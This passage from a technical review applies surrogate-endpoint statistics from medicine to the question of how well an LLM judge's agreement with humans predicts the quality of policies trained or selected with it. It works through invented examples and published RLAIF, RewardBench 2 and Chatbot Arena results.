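In an invented example, replacing judge A with judge B raises the policy's human win rate against a fixed baseline by 9 points. When the researcher compares the two policies on prompts with the same judge-human agreement, a gap of 6 points remains. The proportion explained is 1 − 6/9 = 0.33, so agreement seems to account for a third of the improvement. If agreement accounted for all of it, the proportion would be 1.

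In practice the estimate is very unstable because it depends on a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Freedman and colleagues calculated it for a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took the drug cholestyramine or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. Adjusting for cholesterol level at one year halved the drug's estimated effect on heart disease, from −0.26 to −0.13 on the log-odds scale. The proportion explained was therefore 0.50, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91. In the eye trial, the estimate was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35.

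The main problem in the cholesterol trial was that the unadjusted effect was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues concluded that validation will usually be weak unless the effect is at least four times its standard error. Even at four times, if the surrogate explained the whole effect, a trial like theirs would have a 92% chance of showing that it explained more than half, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explained more than three-quarters.

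Suppose the win rate in the invented example rose from 55% to 64%. Measuring that gap to within a quarter of its size, as the rule requires, would take about 950 human comparisons for each policy. That number accounts only for random variation in the prompts and raters. Each judge trained only one policy, so chance differences between training runs also contribute to the 9 points, and adding prompts can't remove them. A drug trial has less trouble with this because each patient responds to the treatment separately.

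This proportion can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever adjustment reverses the direction of the effect. Buyse and Molenberghs attribute the problem to combining two different quantities, and recommend reporting them separately. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association is the strength of the relationship between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment. In the eye trial, the adjusted association was strong, with an odds ratio of 18.5 (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 38.8). The relative effect was 0.94, but its confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. Similarly, a researcher could be sure that agreement and quality are associated across prompts and still have little idea how much a better judge will improve quality.

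### Common causes and principal stratification

All of these calculations adjust for the surrogate as if the researcher had set its value, but randomisation only determines who gets which treatment. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) explains that the surrogate takes its value afterwards, so other factors can influence both it and the outcome. For judges, prompt difficulty is an obvious common cause. On an easy prompt, the judge is likely to agree with people and the policy is likely to answer well, even if the judge's agreement has no effect on the quality of the policy's answer.

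The next example is also invented, with exaggerated numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. The prompts are split equally into easy, medium and hard. Judge B agrees with people on more prompts than judge A, but this extra agreement doesn't improve the policy. B also happens to reward clear formatting, which improves the policy by 15 points on every kind of prompt.

| Prompts | A agrees with people | B agrees with people | Good answers, policy trained on A | Good answers, policy trained on B |
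|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | yes | 80% | 95% |
| Medium | no | yes | 50% | 65% |
| Hard | no | no | 20% | 35% |

Adjusting for agreement removes the 15-point gap between the two policies. A agrees with people only on the easy prompts, where its policy gives good answers 80% of the time. B agrees with people on the easy and medium prompts, where its policy averages (95 + 65)/2 = 80%. On the prompts where its judge disagrees with people, each policy averages 35%. The data therefore meet all four of Prentice's criteria, and the proportion explained is exactly 1. A developer would conclude that agreement caused the whole improvement. But if the next judge had even higher agreement and did not reward clear formatting, its policy would be worse.

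In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin addressed this problem with principal stratification, which Weir and Taylor describe. Researchers group patients by the pair of values the surrogate would take, one under each treatment, and compare outcomes within each group. The groups are fixed before treatment, so each comparison is a fair test of the treatment. A good surrogate must satisfy causal necessity, which means the treatment doesn't affect the outcome in patients whose surrogate it doesn't change. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, extend the idea to a surface that shows how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome.

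The rows of the table above are principal strata. Agreement is the same under both judges within the easy prompts and within the hard ones, yet quality rises by 15 points in each group. Causal necessity therefore fails, which reveals the error that Prentice's criteria missed.

Principal stratification is difficult to apply in medicine because each patient receives only one of the treatments, so nobody observes both values of the surrogate. Statisticians have to make assumptions about the missing value. This is much less of a problem for judge researchers, because both judges can score the same pair of answers and both policies can respond to the same prompt.

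However, what a policy learns on one prompt affects its answers to others, whereas one patient's pill in a drug trial usually doesn't affect another patient. B's better verdicts on medium prompts might improve the policy on easy prompts too, which would look like a failure of causal necessity even though B's higher agreement caused the improvement. To distinguish this spillover from a real failure, a researcher could train a third policy on a hybrid judge that copies B where B has the higher agreement and copies A everywhere else.

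### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can be worth improving everywhere and still mislead about a particular treatment. Suppose, in another invented example, that judge B gains 5 points of agreement on 80% of prompts, where each point is worth 1 unit of quality. On the other 20%, where each point is worth 5 units, it loses 10 points. Then:

change in average agreement = 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +2 points

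change in average quality = 0.8 × 5 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 × 5 = −6 units

The 20% might be medical questions, where a judge's mistakes do more damage than on requests for a poem. Overall agreement then goes up and the policy gets worse, even though more agreement on any one kind of prompt makes the policy better. This is the surrogate paradox, which became notorious because of the drugs tested in CAST. *Criteria for surrogate end points* named the paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet the formal definitions, including the one based on principal stratification.

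Let d be the change in agreement on a type of prompt and w the worth of a point there. The change in quality is the average of w × d, which splits into two parts:

average of w × d = (average w) × (average d) + covariance of w and d

In the example, a point is worth 1.8 units on average and the average change is 2 points, so a developer who knew only the averages would predict a gain of 3.6 units. The covariance is −9.6, because B's agreement rose where a point is worth least and fell where it is worth most. Adding this to 3.6 gives −6 units. When the average worth and average gain are both positive, this kind of paradox requires a negative covariance larger in magnitude than their product.

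The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele worked out conditions that together rule out the paradox, and MacCormick and colleagues present them as three questions about a treatment. Applied to a judge, they require that:

- B does not harm the policy by any route other than agreement.
- The link between agreement and quality is not just the result of a common cause, such as the difficulty of the prompts.
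- B raises agreement on the prompts where agreement improves the policy.

The invented example violates only the last condition, whereas the CAST drugs probably violated the first. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a judge that violates one of them may still train a better policy.

A developer can check part of the last condition before training by breaking agreement down by type of prompt. If B's agreement is at least as high as A's on every type, and extra agreement never makes the policy worse, no term in the sum can be negative. But the breakdown helps only if the developer has thought of the right types, and judging the other two conditions takes background knowledge that the developer can't get from one comparison. According to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, VanderWeele concluded that the best way to assess the risk is to study the surrogate over many trials.

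### Two labelling prompts and two policies

The closest real experiment is in an appendix to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the preference labels that people supply in RLHF. The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 Large choose between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on its choices, and used that reward model to train a much smaller policy.

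Lee and colleagues trained two policies, each using labels from a different prompt. The basic prompt asked which summary was better, and the labeller's choices matched human preferences 76.1% of the time. The detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and told the labeller to explain its reasoning before choosing, which gave 78.0% agreement. When people compared summaries from the two policies, they preferred the one from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, a statistically significant difference. This fits the hypothesis that higher agreement produces a better policy, but Lee and colleagues warn that they compared only two policies and that definitive conclusions would need more rigorous experiments.

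We can check the first two of Prentice's criteria with this pair. The policies differed in quality, although part of the difference came from length, and adjusting for length reduces the 59% to 55%. The labels also differed in agreement, by 1.9 points. With 3,000 to 4,000 test items, that gap is probably not just noise, but the detailed prompt had the highest agreement of the eleven that Lee and colleagues tried, so luck may have raised its result a little.

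Comparing these two judges can't test the link or full capture. Each prompt has only one agreement figure, which identifies the prompt, so adjusting for agreement leaves no difference between prompts to estimate. The number of words in each labelling prompt would "explain" the 59% just as well. A real test needs agreement and policy quality measured on the same items, but Lee and colleagues measured agreement on the labelled pairs and collected human rankings of the policies on a separate test set.

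The second criterion also has a problem, because the prediction depends on where a developer measures agreement. The policy was trained on the scores of a reward model, which was itself trained on the labeller's choices. Agreement measured on the labeller predicts the better policy. But the reward model from the basic prompt matched held-out human preferences 77.9% of the time, against 74.2% for the one from the detailed prompt, so a developer who measured agreement there would choose the basic prompt, which led to the worse policy.

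The same study has four other comparisons where one reward model was more accurate than the other. In this table, the "new" policy is the one trained after the change.

| Change | Reward model accuracy | Result for the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt to detailed prompt, summaries | 77.9% to 74.2% | people preferred it 59% of the time |
| Small labeller to large labeller, summaries | 66.4% to 74.2% | win rate over the untrained baseline rose from 68% to 71% |
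| AI labels to human labels, summaries | 74.2% to 79.3% | people preferred it 50% of the time |
| AI labels to human labels, helpful dialogue | 67.8% to 76.0% | people preferred it 48% of the time |
| AI labels to human labels, harmless dialogue | 69.7% to 72.1% | harmless answers fell from 88% to 76% |

The policy did not clearly improve after any of the four increases in accuracy, but it did after the one decrease. This may be partly because the reward models trained on human labels were tested on labels from the same dataset, so some of their extra accuracy may have come from fitting those labellers' habits.

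A developer can learn little from one relative effect, as the comparison of small and large labellers shows. Against the baseline, the policies from the basic and detailed prompts won 63% and 67% of comparisons, a gain of 4 points for a 1.9-point increase in labeller agreement. The small labeller's agreement was 62.7%, which is 15.3 points below the large one's. At the same ratio, its policy's win rate would have been about 32 points lower. It was 3 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant, and after adjustment for length both policies won 59%.

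Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had the small labeller score summaries directly during training. People preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over the one trained earlier with the small labeller and a reward model. This advantage was about as large as the detailed prompt's advantage over the basic one, and it came from using the same labeller differently.

The harmless dialogue result looks most like a surrogate paradox, because the policy trained with the more accurate reward model gave harmful answers twice as often (24% against 12%). It is one only if agreement and harmlessness are positively linked, which Lee and colleagues did not measure.

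## Testing agreement across many training runs

When a developer compares only two judges, agreement and policy quality can both rise for unrelated reasons. A researcher who trains policies on many judges can check whether larger gains in agreement come with larger gains in quality. Medical statisticians began pooling trials in the late 1990s to run the same kind of check on surrogate endpoints, which are measures that stand in for the outcome of interest. *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints* (Ensor, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 88 papers on how to validate surrogates and concluded that causal methods such as principal stratification may be better in theory, but that methods using many trials were ahead in practice, mainly because they are easier to interpret and compute.

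### Each judge swap as one trial

*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) describes the basic method. Each randomised trial gives one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true endpoint on the other. The researcher fits a line and measures how closely the points follow it. For judges, each point compares training with judge A to training with judge B. One axis shows the change in judge-human agreement, and the other shows the change in policy quality.

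Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes turned this idea into a statistical model in 1997. In the notation that Weir and Taylor use, it is:

θᵢ ~ Normal(α + βγᵢ, τ²)

For swap i, γᵢ is the change in agreement and θᵢ is the change in quality. The slope β is the average change in quality for each additional point of agreement. The intercept α is the average change in quality when agreement stays the same, and it should be zero. τ is the standard deviation of the points around the line, so it measures how much the change in quality varies between swaps with the same change in agreement. A useful surrogate needs a nonzero slope, and a perfect one also needs τ = 0.

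As an invented example, suppose α is 0, β is 0.8 and τ is 3. A new judge with 5 more points of agreement should then improve the policy by 4 points on average, with a 9% chance of making it worse. If the new judge gains only 2 points of agreement, the chance of a worse policy is 30%.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, developed a related approach with two measures. Individual-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients. Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate, which equals the squared correlation between the two sets of effects. At 1, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and at 0 the two have no linear relationship.

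Researchers who study judges usually train one policy on each of several judges, with no fixed pairs. Any judge can serve as the baseline, because subtracting its agreement and its policy's quality from those of the others shifts every point by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. So the correlation between agreement and policy quality across a set of judges is already a trial-level result. Twelve judges form 66 pairs, but these don't count as 66 trials, because they all come from the same twelve training runs. If all the runs share a starting model and a training algorithm, the result might not hold for other models or algorithms.

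### Surrogacy within and across experiments

Schultzberg proves that individual-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent by constructing two artificial sets of experiments. In one set, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so every experiment meets Prentice's criteria. But a unit of the surrogate is worth a different amount in different experiments. There are four kinds of experiment, all equally common:

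| Effect on the surrogate | Worth of one unit of the surrogate | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Whether the surrogate rises by 1 or by 2, the outcome improves half the time and gets worse half the time. Trial-level R² is therefore 0, even though the surrogate accounts for the whole effect in each experiment.

This result depends on greater agreement improving the policy in some cases and making it worse in others. If a judge affected the policy's quality only through agreement, and more agreement always helped, then every gain in agreement would improve the policy, and only the size of the improvement would be hard to predict. In practice, though, if some labellers reward flattery, a judge that agrees with them more often may train a worse policy.

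In Schultzberg's other set of experiments, the treatment raises the surrogate and the outcome by exactly the same amount, so trial-level R² is 1. But each person's surrogate and outcome also include separate random noise, so the surrogate doesn't predict the outcome among people on the same treatment, and Prentice's full capture criterion fails. The equivalent would be a better judge that raises average agreement and average quality together, even though its agreement on a particular prompt doesn't predict how well the policy answers that prompt.

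A trial-level test is also easier to set up, because agreement and quality don't have to be measured on the same items. Each comparison by Lee and colleagues could therefore be a point on the graph, even though their data can't be used to test full capture.

### Correcting for measurement noise

Each point on the graph is only an estimate, because researchers measure agreement on a limited number of labelled items and quality on a limited number of answers. The random errors scatter the points, which makes the observed R² lower than the true one. To calculate how much lower, Schultzberg uses the reliability of each measurement, the share of its observed variance that reflects real differences:

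reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Schultzberg's main example is a company that keeps changing its customer-support agent and measures each change both offline and with real users. The true effects on the offline score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, for a reliability of 4/5 = 0.8. The true effects on users have a variance of 0.09 and error adds another 0.09, for a reliability of 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed value will be about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Someone who ignored the noise would conclude that the offline score explains about 24% of the variation in user outcomes, when it explains 60%.

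Fortunately, the researcher can usually estimate the error variances and subtract them. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, they increase both variances but don't change the covariance on average. In the example, the square of the covariance is 0.216, so:

observed R² = 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

corrected R² = 0.216 / ((5 − 1) × (0.18 − 0.09)) = 0.6

Noise on this scale is realistic for judges. If a judge is 75% accurate, an estimate from 200 labelled pairs has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the candidate judges' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each judge has its own sample of pairs, the reliability of the accuracy figures is only about 0.5. With 2,000 pairs per judge, it would be about 0.9.

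Schultzberg ran simulations with 200 interventions, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimates of R² averaged 0.13 and the corrected ones 0.53. The corrected estimates still had a typical error of 0.17, so the correction removes most of the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Medical researchers make a similar adjustment, but Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, note that the calculation often fails to converge on an answer.

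The correction also needs accurate error variances. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the reported standard errors were 20% too small, and the corrected R² averaged 0.34 when the true value was 0.60. People who study judges could easily understate their standard errors by leaving out chance differences between training runs. To measure those differences, they would need to train several policies on the same judge with different random seeds.

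Correlated errors, by contrast, inflate R². When the errors in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.3, a true R² of 0.60 appeared as 0.86, and with a correlation of 0.5 it appeared as 0.98. Errors could be correlated if a researcher measured both agreement and policy quality with the same prompts and the same gold judge.

Selection can also inflate the result. Developers may train policies only with judges that have passed some minimum level of agreement, which narrows the range of agreement in the data. Schultzberg gives an example in which the log includes only interventions with above-average surrogate results. The observed variance of the surrogate effects falls from 1.5 to about 0.55, and the correction then subtracts 0.5 for noise. This leaves so little variance that the formula gives an impossible R² above 1. The standard repair sets it to 1, although the true value is 0.6.

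Finally, subtracting variances does not correct systematic errors. Suppose a gold judge correctly passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones, and a new training judge raises the policy's share of good answers from 63% to 65%. If the gold judge passes only 87% of the new policy's good answers, perhaps because of their style, the measured pass rate falls from 58.55% to 58.3% even though the policy has improved. Scoring more answers would only make the wrong result more precise. The researcher needs human labels on answers from both policies to detect the problem.

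### Pooling different kinds of judges

Schultzberg shows that combining results from quite different judges, as a researcher with too few runs might do, can produce a strong correlation even when there is none within each group of judges. Suppose small judges average 3 units below the overall mean on both agreement and policy quality, and large judges average 3 units above it. Within each group, agreement and quality both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is 0.

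When the researcher merges two groups of equal size, the gap between them adds 3² = 9 to each variance and to the covariance. Each variance becomes 10 and the covariance becomes 9, so:

pooled R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

Large judges train better policies than small ones, as the pooled figure suggests. But a developer choosing between two large judges can't use the figure to predict whether the one with higher agreement will train a better policy.

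Pooling groups can also mislead when the differences between them are less extreme. Schultzberg simulated one group of interventions with an R² of 0.72 and another with an R² of 0.02. The pooled R² was 0.27, which was not accurate for either group. When decisions about the weaker group relied on the pooled relationship, 10.6% of the approved changes were not real improvements, although the rule was meant to keep this figure below 5%.

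Schultzberg therefore recommends defining the classes before estimating anything and never pooling across them. Researchers can also fit a separate line to each candidate class and test whether the slopes differ. With judges, sensible classes might separate reward models from prompted judges, or judges that reason from those that don't. But each division leaves fewer runs per class, and with only a handful in each, the test is unlikely to detect a real difference in slopes.

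### An application to news headlines

Schultzberg also tried the full method on real experiments from Upworthy, a media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded which ones they clicked. The public archive contains 32,487 experiments. Schultzberg used a portion that its curators set aside for exploratory work, and removed experiments that were affected by a known randomisation fault or had too few readers. Keeping one headline change from each remaining experiment left 183 interventions.

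The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly the headline described what readers would get. The surrogate effect was the change in this rating from one headline to another, and the true effect was the change in the click rate.

Both measurements were fairly reliable (0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks), so noise could have lowered R² by only about a third. After correcting for this noise, R² was 0.023, meaning the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. Schultzberg also divided the headline changes into ten classes, such as those that added or removed a particular text feature. The highest R² in any class was 0.15, and in every class the data were compatible with no relationship. But each class contained only 9 to 27 changes, too few to rule out a useful relationship in one of them.

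The result is unsurprising, because the judge rated informativeness and the outcome was clicks. A headline may attract more clicks because it withholds the point of the story. The Upworthy data are weak evidence about whether agreement predicts policy quality, since they involve no model training and the surrogate is the judge's score, not its agreement with people. But they show that a precise surrogate can be almost useless when it measures something other than the outcome of interest.

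### How much a few runs can settle

The Upworthy analysis had 183 interventions because headline tests are cheap. Training runs are expensive, so a study of judges may include fewer than twenty. Suppose a researcher trains 17 policies, each with a different judge, and finds a correlation of 0.5 between agreement and policy quality. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.79, so agreement could explain anywhere from almost none to just over 60% of the variation in quality (R²).

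The interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). On that scale, the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of runs. For 17 runs it is 0.27. Halving it takes 59 runs, and the interval for a correlation of 0.5 would still be 0.28 to 0.67. These intervals are for the observed correlation, before any correction for noise. The correction raises the estimate but makes it less certain, because it divides by variances that are themselves estimates.

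Sample size therefore matters when interpreting the correlations for judges and policies in the next section. A correlation of 0.5 from 17 runs is reasonable evidence that agreement has some predictive value, but poor evidence of how much.

### IQWiG's thresholds and the objections to them

How high should the correlation be before people rely on a surrogate? The best-known numerical answer comes from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses whether medical treatments benefit patients. IQWiG's *Surrogatendpunkte in der Onkologie* (2011) sets these thresholds for R, the correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the patient-relevant outcome:

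| 95% confidence interval for R | Verdict on the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Lower limit is 0.85 or higher | valid |
| Upper limit is 0.7 or lower | not valid |
| Anything else | unclear |

These are correlations, so the equivalent R² values are about 0.72 and 0.49. IQWiG also gives a verdict of "valid" or "not valid" only when the validation study is highly reliable. It expects such a study to have, among other things, a systematic collection of trials, clearly defined endpoints, and a sufficiently narrow range of diseases and treatments.

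With 17 training runs, a researcher would need an observed correlation of at least 0.945 to call agreement valid by this standard, and 0.33 or less to call it not valid. The example of 0.5 falls between these thresholds, so it is inconclusive. If the observed correlation were 0.9, raising the lower limit to 0.85 would take 86 runs. Liu and colleagues needed five days per run with a reasoning judge, so 86 runs would take more than a year on their eight GPU nodes. Experiments with smaller models would need much less compute, but the results might not carry over to larger ones.

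Few surrogates in medicine have met the standard either. IQWiG examined 21 publications on surrogates in colon and breast cancer and found that none consistently met recognised quality criteria. Disease-free survival in early colon cancer correlated highly with overall survival, but IQWiG did not accept this as proof because the two studies behind it had low reliability (*Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology*, 2011, an English summary of the original report). Regulators often approve drugs without such evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of US cancer drug approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019, in which 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality, and only 5% had a correlation of 0.85 or higher.

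Kemp and Prasad object that the thresholds are arbitrary, and other researchers have chosen different ones. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, an analysis of lung cancer trials, classes a trial-level R² above 0.5 as good, above 0.75 as very good and above 0.9 as excellent. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a review, counts a surrogate as valid when R² is at least 0.6. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.8 has an R² of 0.64. It would be good on the lung cancer scale and valid under the review's rule, but IQWiG could not call it valid however many trials supported it.

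In its 2011 report, IQWiG proposed its numbers for discussion and acknowledged that no threshold was generally accepted. Its current handbook, *General Methods* (2025), gives no numerical cut-off. IQWiG still asks for a high correlation both among patients and between treatment effects, and gives more weight to the latter because its decisions concern groups of patients. It also requires evidence from comparable treatments, such as drugs that work in a similar way.

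Drug companies object that a good surrogate can fail validation simply because there are too few trials. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, ran simulations and concluded that validation is unrealistic with five or fewer studies. Both work for the drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim, which has an interest in looser rules. They also set the underlying correlation at 0.85, the same value that the lower confidence limit has to reach, so the correlation test had little chance of succeeding. But the problem is real, because with five trials even a good surrogate would need an observed correlation of about 0.99 to pass. A strict rule protects patients from bad surrogates but also rejects some good ones, and a developer who can retrain a model next week may prefer a different balance.

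Sofeu and Rondeau summarise a deeper criticism from Gail and colleagues. In practice R² is never exactly 1, so some uncertainty about the true effect remains however precisely researchers measure the surrogate. If they measured the outcome directly, they could make the uncertainty as small as they liked by enrolling more patients. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrong decision, so no fixed value of R² below 1 can serve as a general cutoff.

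R² also depends on the range of treatments in the data. In the invented example with a slope of 0.8 and a τ of 3, R² is 0.64 if the gains in agreement have a standard deviation of 5 points, but 0.22 if they have a standard deviation of 2. In both cases, a 5-point gain has a 9% chance of producing a worse policy. A developer deciding on a particular swap needs that probability more than R². Partly for this reason, IQWiG allows a surrogate of unclear validity to support a conclusion if the treatment's effect on it exceeds the surrogate threshold effect. This threshold is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which a benefit can be predicted.

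## What experiments pairing judges with trained models have found

Since 2024, researchers in five studies have measured the accuracy of several judges, used each judge to train a policy or choose among its answers, and compared the results. The correlation between accuracy and outcome is highest for best-of-N, where the judge only selects answers. The correlation is lower in training and depends heavily on which judges the researchers included.

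### Best-of-N

The largest study by far is *RewardBench 2*. Its test set has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers used programs, language models or their own checks to decide which answer was right, depending on the area. The scores therefore measure accuracy against an answer key, which isn't quite the same as agreement with ordinary users.

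To measure the outcome, the researchers had a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven task benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Each of 113 judges picked the answers it rated highest, and the researchers scored those. The correlation between a judge's average accuracy and its average task score was 0.87, so accuracy explains about 76% of the variation in task scores (R²). Accuracy on the factual questions was the best single predictor, probably because spotting errors helps with almost any task.

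The design favours a high correlation in two ways. The researchers chose a weak model because stronger ones got more of their 16 answers right, which left the judges less to choose between. A developer with a strong model may face the same problem. The judges also varied widely in accuracy, which tends to raise R².

Wen and colleagues ran a more artificial experiment that gave them control over how the judges differed. They made ten judges from one language model and one set of about 105,000 preference pairs, but reversed a different share of the preferences for each judge. Each judge then took a turn as the gold judge while the other nine acted as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy in this experiment is the share of test pairs on which a substitute agrees with the gold judge. The outcome is the share of the possible improvement that the substitute achieves:

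(gold score using the substitute − starting gold score) / (gold score using the gold judge − starting gold score)

A value of 1 means that the substitute worked as well as the gold judge itself.

With 1,280 answers per prompt, the correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 (R² = 0.57). Wen and colleagues also tested how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate judge. They gave the choice 1 point if it led to the best result, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third best and so on. This strategy averaged 0.63 points, while choosing at random among nine judges would average 0.31. So accuracy helped in choosing a judge, but the most accurate judge often didn't lead to the best result.

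Accuracy predicted best-of-N results much better when Wen and colleagues varied the size of the language model behind the judge, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, than when they varied the amount of training data. They suggest this was because the judges trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy. They also tested publicly available judges with best-of-32 and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers. More accurate judges generally did better, but judges with similar accuracy could produce noticeably different results.

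### Reinforcement learning

Wen and colleagues then used the same ten judges to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with the KL penalty set to zero. The correlation fell to 0.64 (R² = 0.41), and the average for choosing the most accurate judge fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

The size of that drop is uncertain, because PPO results vary. Wen and colleagues later compared several KL penalties, and with no penalty, the rank correlation across the ten judges was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment.

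The researchers behind *RewardBench 2* also trained 17 policies with PPO, each on a different judge. All the policies started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine task benchmarks. The judges fall into three groups:

| Judges | Number | Judge's accuracy | Policy's average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage and similar prompts to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but with flipped preferences in the training data | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
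| Different lineage or different training prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

Among the nine matched judges, accuracy made no visible difference to the trained policy's score. The policy trained with the least accurate judge scored 60.2, and the one trained with the most accurate judge scored 59.8. This may be partly because the researchers tried various training settings and reported each policy's best checkpoint, which would hide any later decline and make the judges look more alike.

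The five mismatched judges were among the most accurate but trained worse policies. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This model and Tulu 3 descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so even a modest difference in lineage was enough to produce a worse policy. The researchers repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. The other two mismatched judges shared the policy's lineage, but their training prompts came from a different collection.

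The judge that was best at selecting answers was one of the worst for training. It had an accuracy of 72.6 and the highest best-of-N score of all 17 judges (56.4), but the policy trained on it scored only 54.5, barely above the starting model. Another judge, with an accuracy of 49.8, had one of the lowest best-of-N scores (48.0), but the policy trained on it scored 60.2.

The correlation between the judge's accuracy and the policy's score is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three judges trained on flipped preferences. Neither figure describes a stable relationship, because both come mainly from differences between groups, which is the pooling problem Schultzberg warned about.

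### Policies rated by people

Only one of the five studies used human preference as the outcome. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) first measured the accuracy of judges on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes covered answers from 20 models, and the resulting benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

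They then used nine judges to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the judge's top-ranked answer was labelled "chosen", and another answer, picked at random from that judge's ranking, was labelled "rejected". The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without running a judge during training. DPO is a less demanding test of a judge than PPO because the model can't search for new answers that exploit the judge.

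Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and, for comparison, a few untrained models. The next table combines the policies' scores with hard-prompt figures from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, which summarizes the same study. The third column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the 20 models matched people's ranking.

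| Judge | Accuracy on hard prompts | Rank correlation over 20 models | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
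| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained starting model scored 1178, so four of the nine judges produced no improvement voters could detect. The differences between policies are also modest. On Chatbot Arena's scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the policies' scores. For accuracy on hard prompts alone, the figures in the table give a correlation of 0.71. In 27 of the 35 pairs of judges whose policies did not tie, the more accurate judge trained the more popular policy.

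However, this result depends heavily on the two Athene judges, which came first and second on both measures. Without them, the correlation on hard prompts falls to 0.28, and the more accurate judge wins in only 12 of 20 pairs. Some of the same researchers also built the Athene judges, which may be unusually well suited to this website's voters.

Noise in the votes can't explain much of the scatter, because each score's margin of error is about 10 points, which is small compared with the spread between policies. Differences between training runs might explain more, but this is unknown because the researchers trained only one policy per judge.

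Shared lineage between the judge and the policy seems to have mattered less here than in the PPO runs. InternLM2 7B belongs to a different model family from the policy, but training with it produced the third-best model. Skywork Llama 8B builds on the same Llama 3.1 generation as the policy, and the model trained with it did no better than the starting model.

### Which measures of agreement predict best

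Frick and colleagues compared many ways of scoring a judge, and accuracy on individual pairs predicted the votes best. How well a judge ranked the 20 models had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy it trained. For example, Skywork Gemma 27B ranked the models better than any of the other eight judges, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs and trained one of the worst policies. Ranking models is easier because errors on individual answers cancel out.

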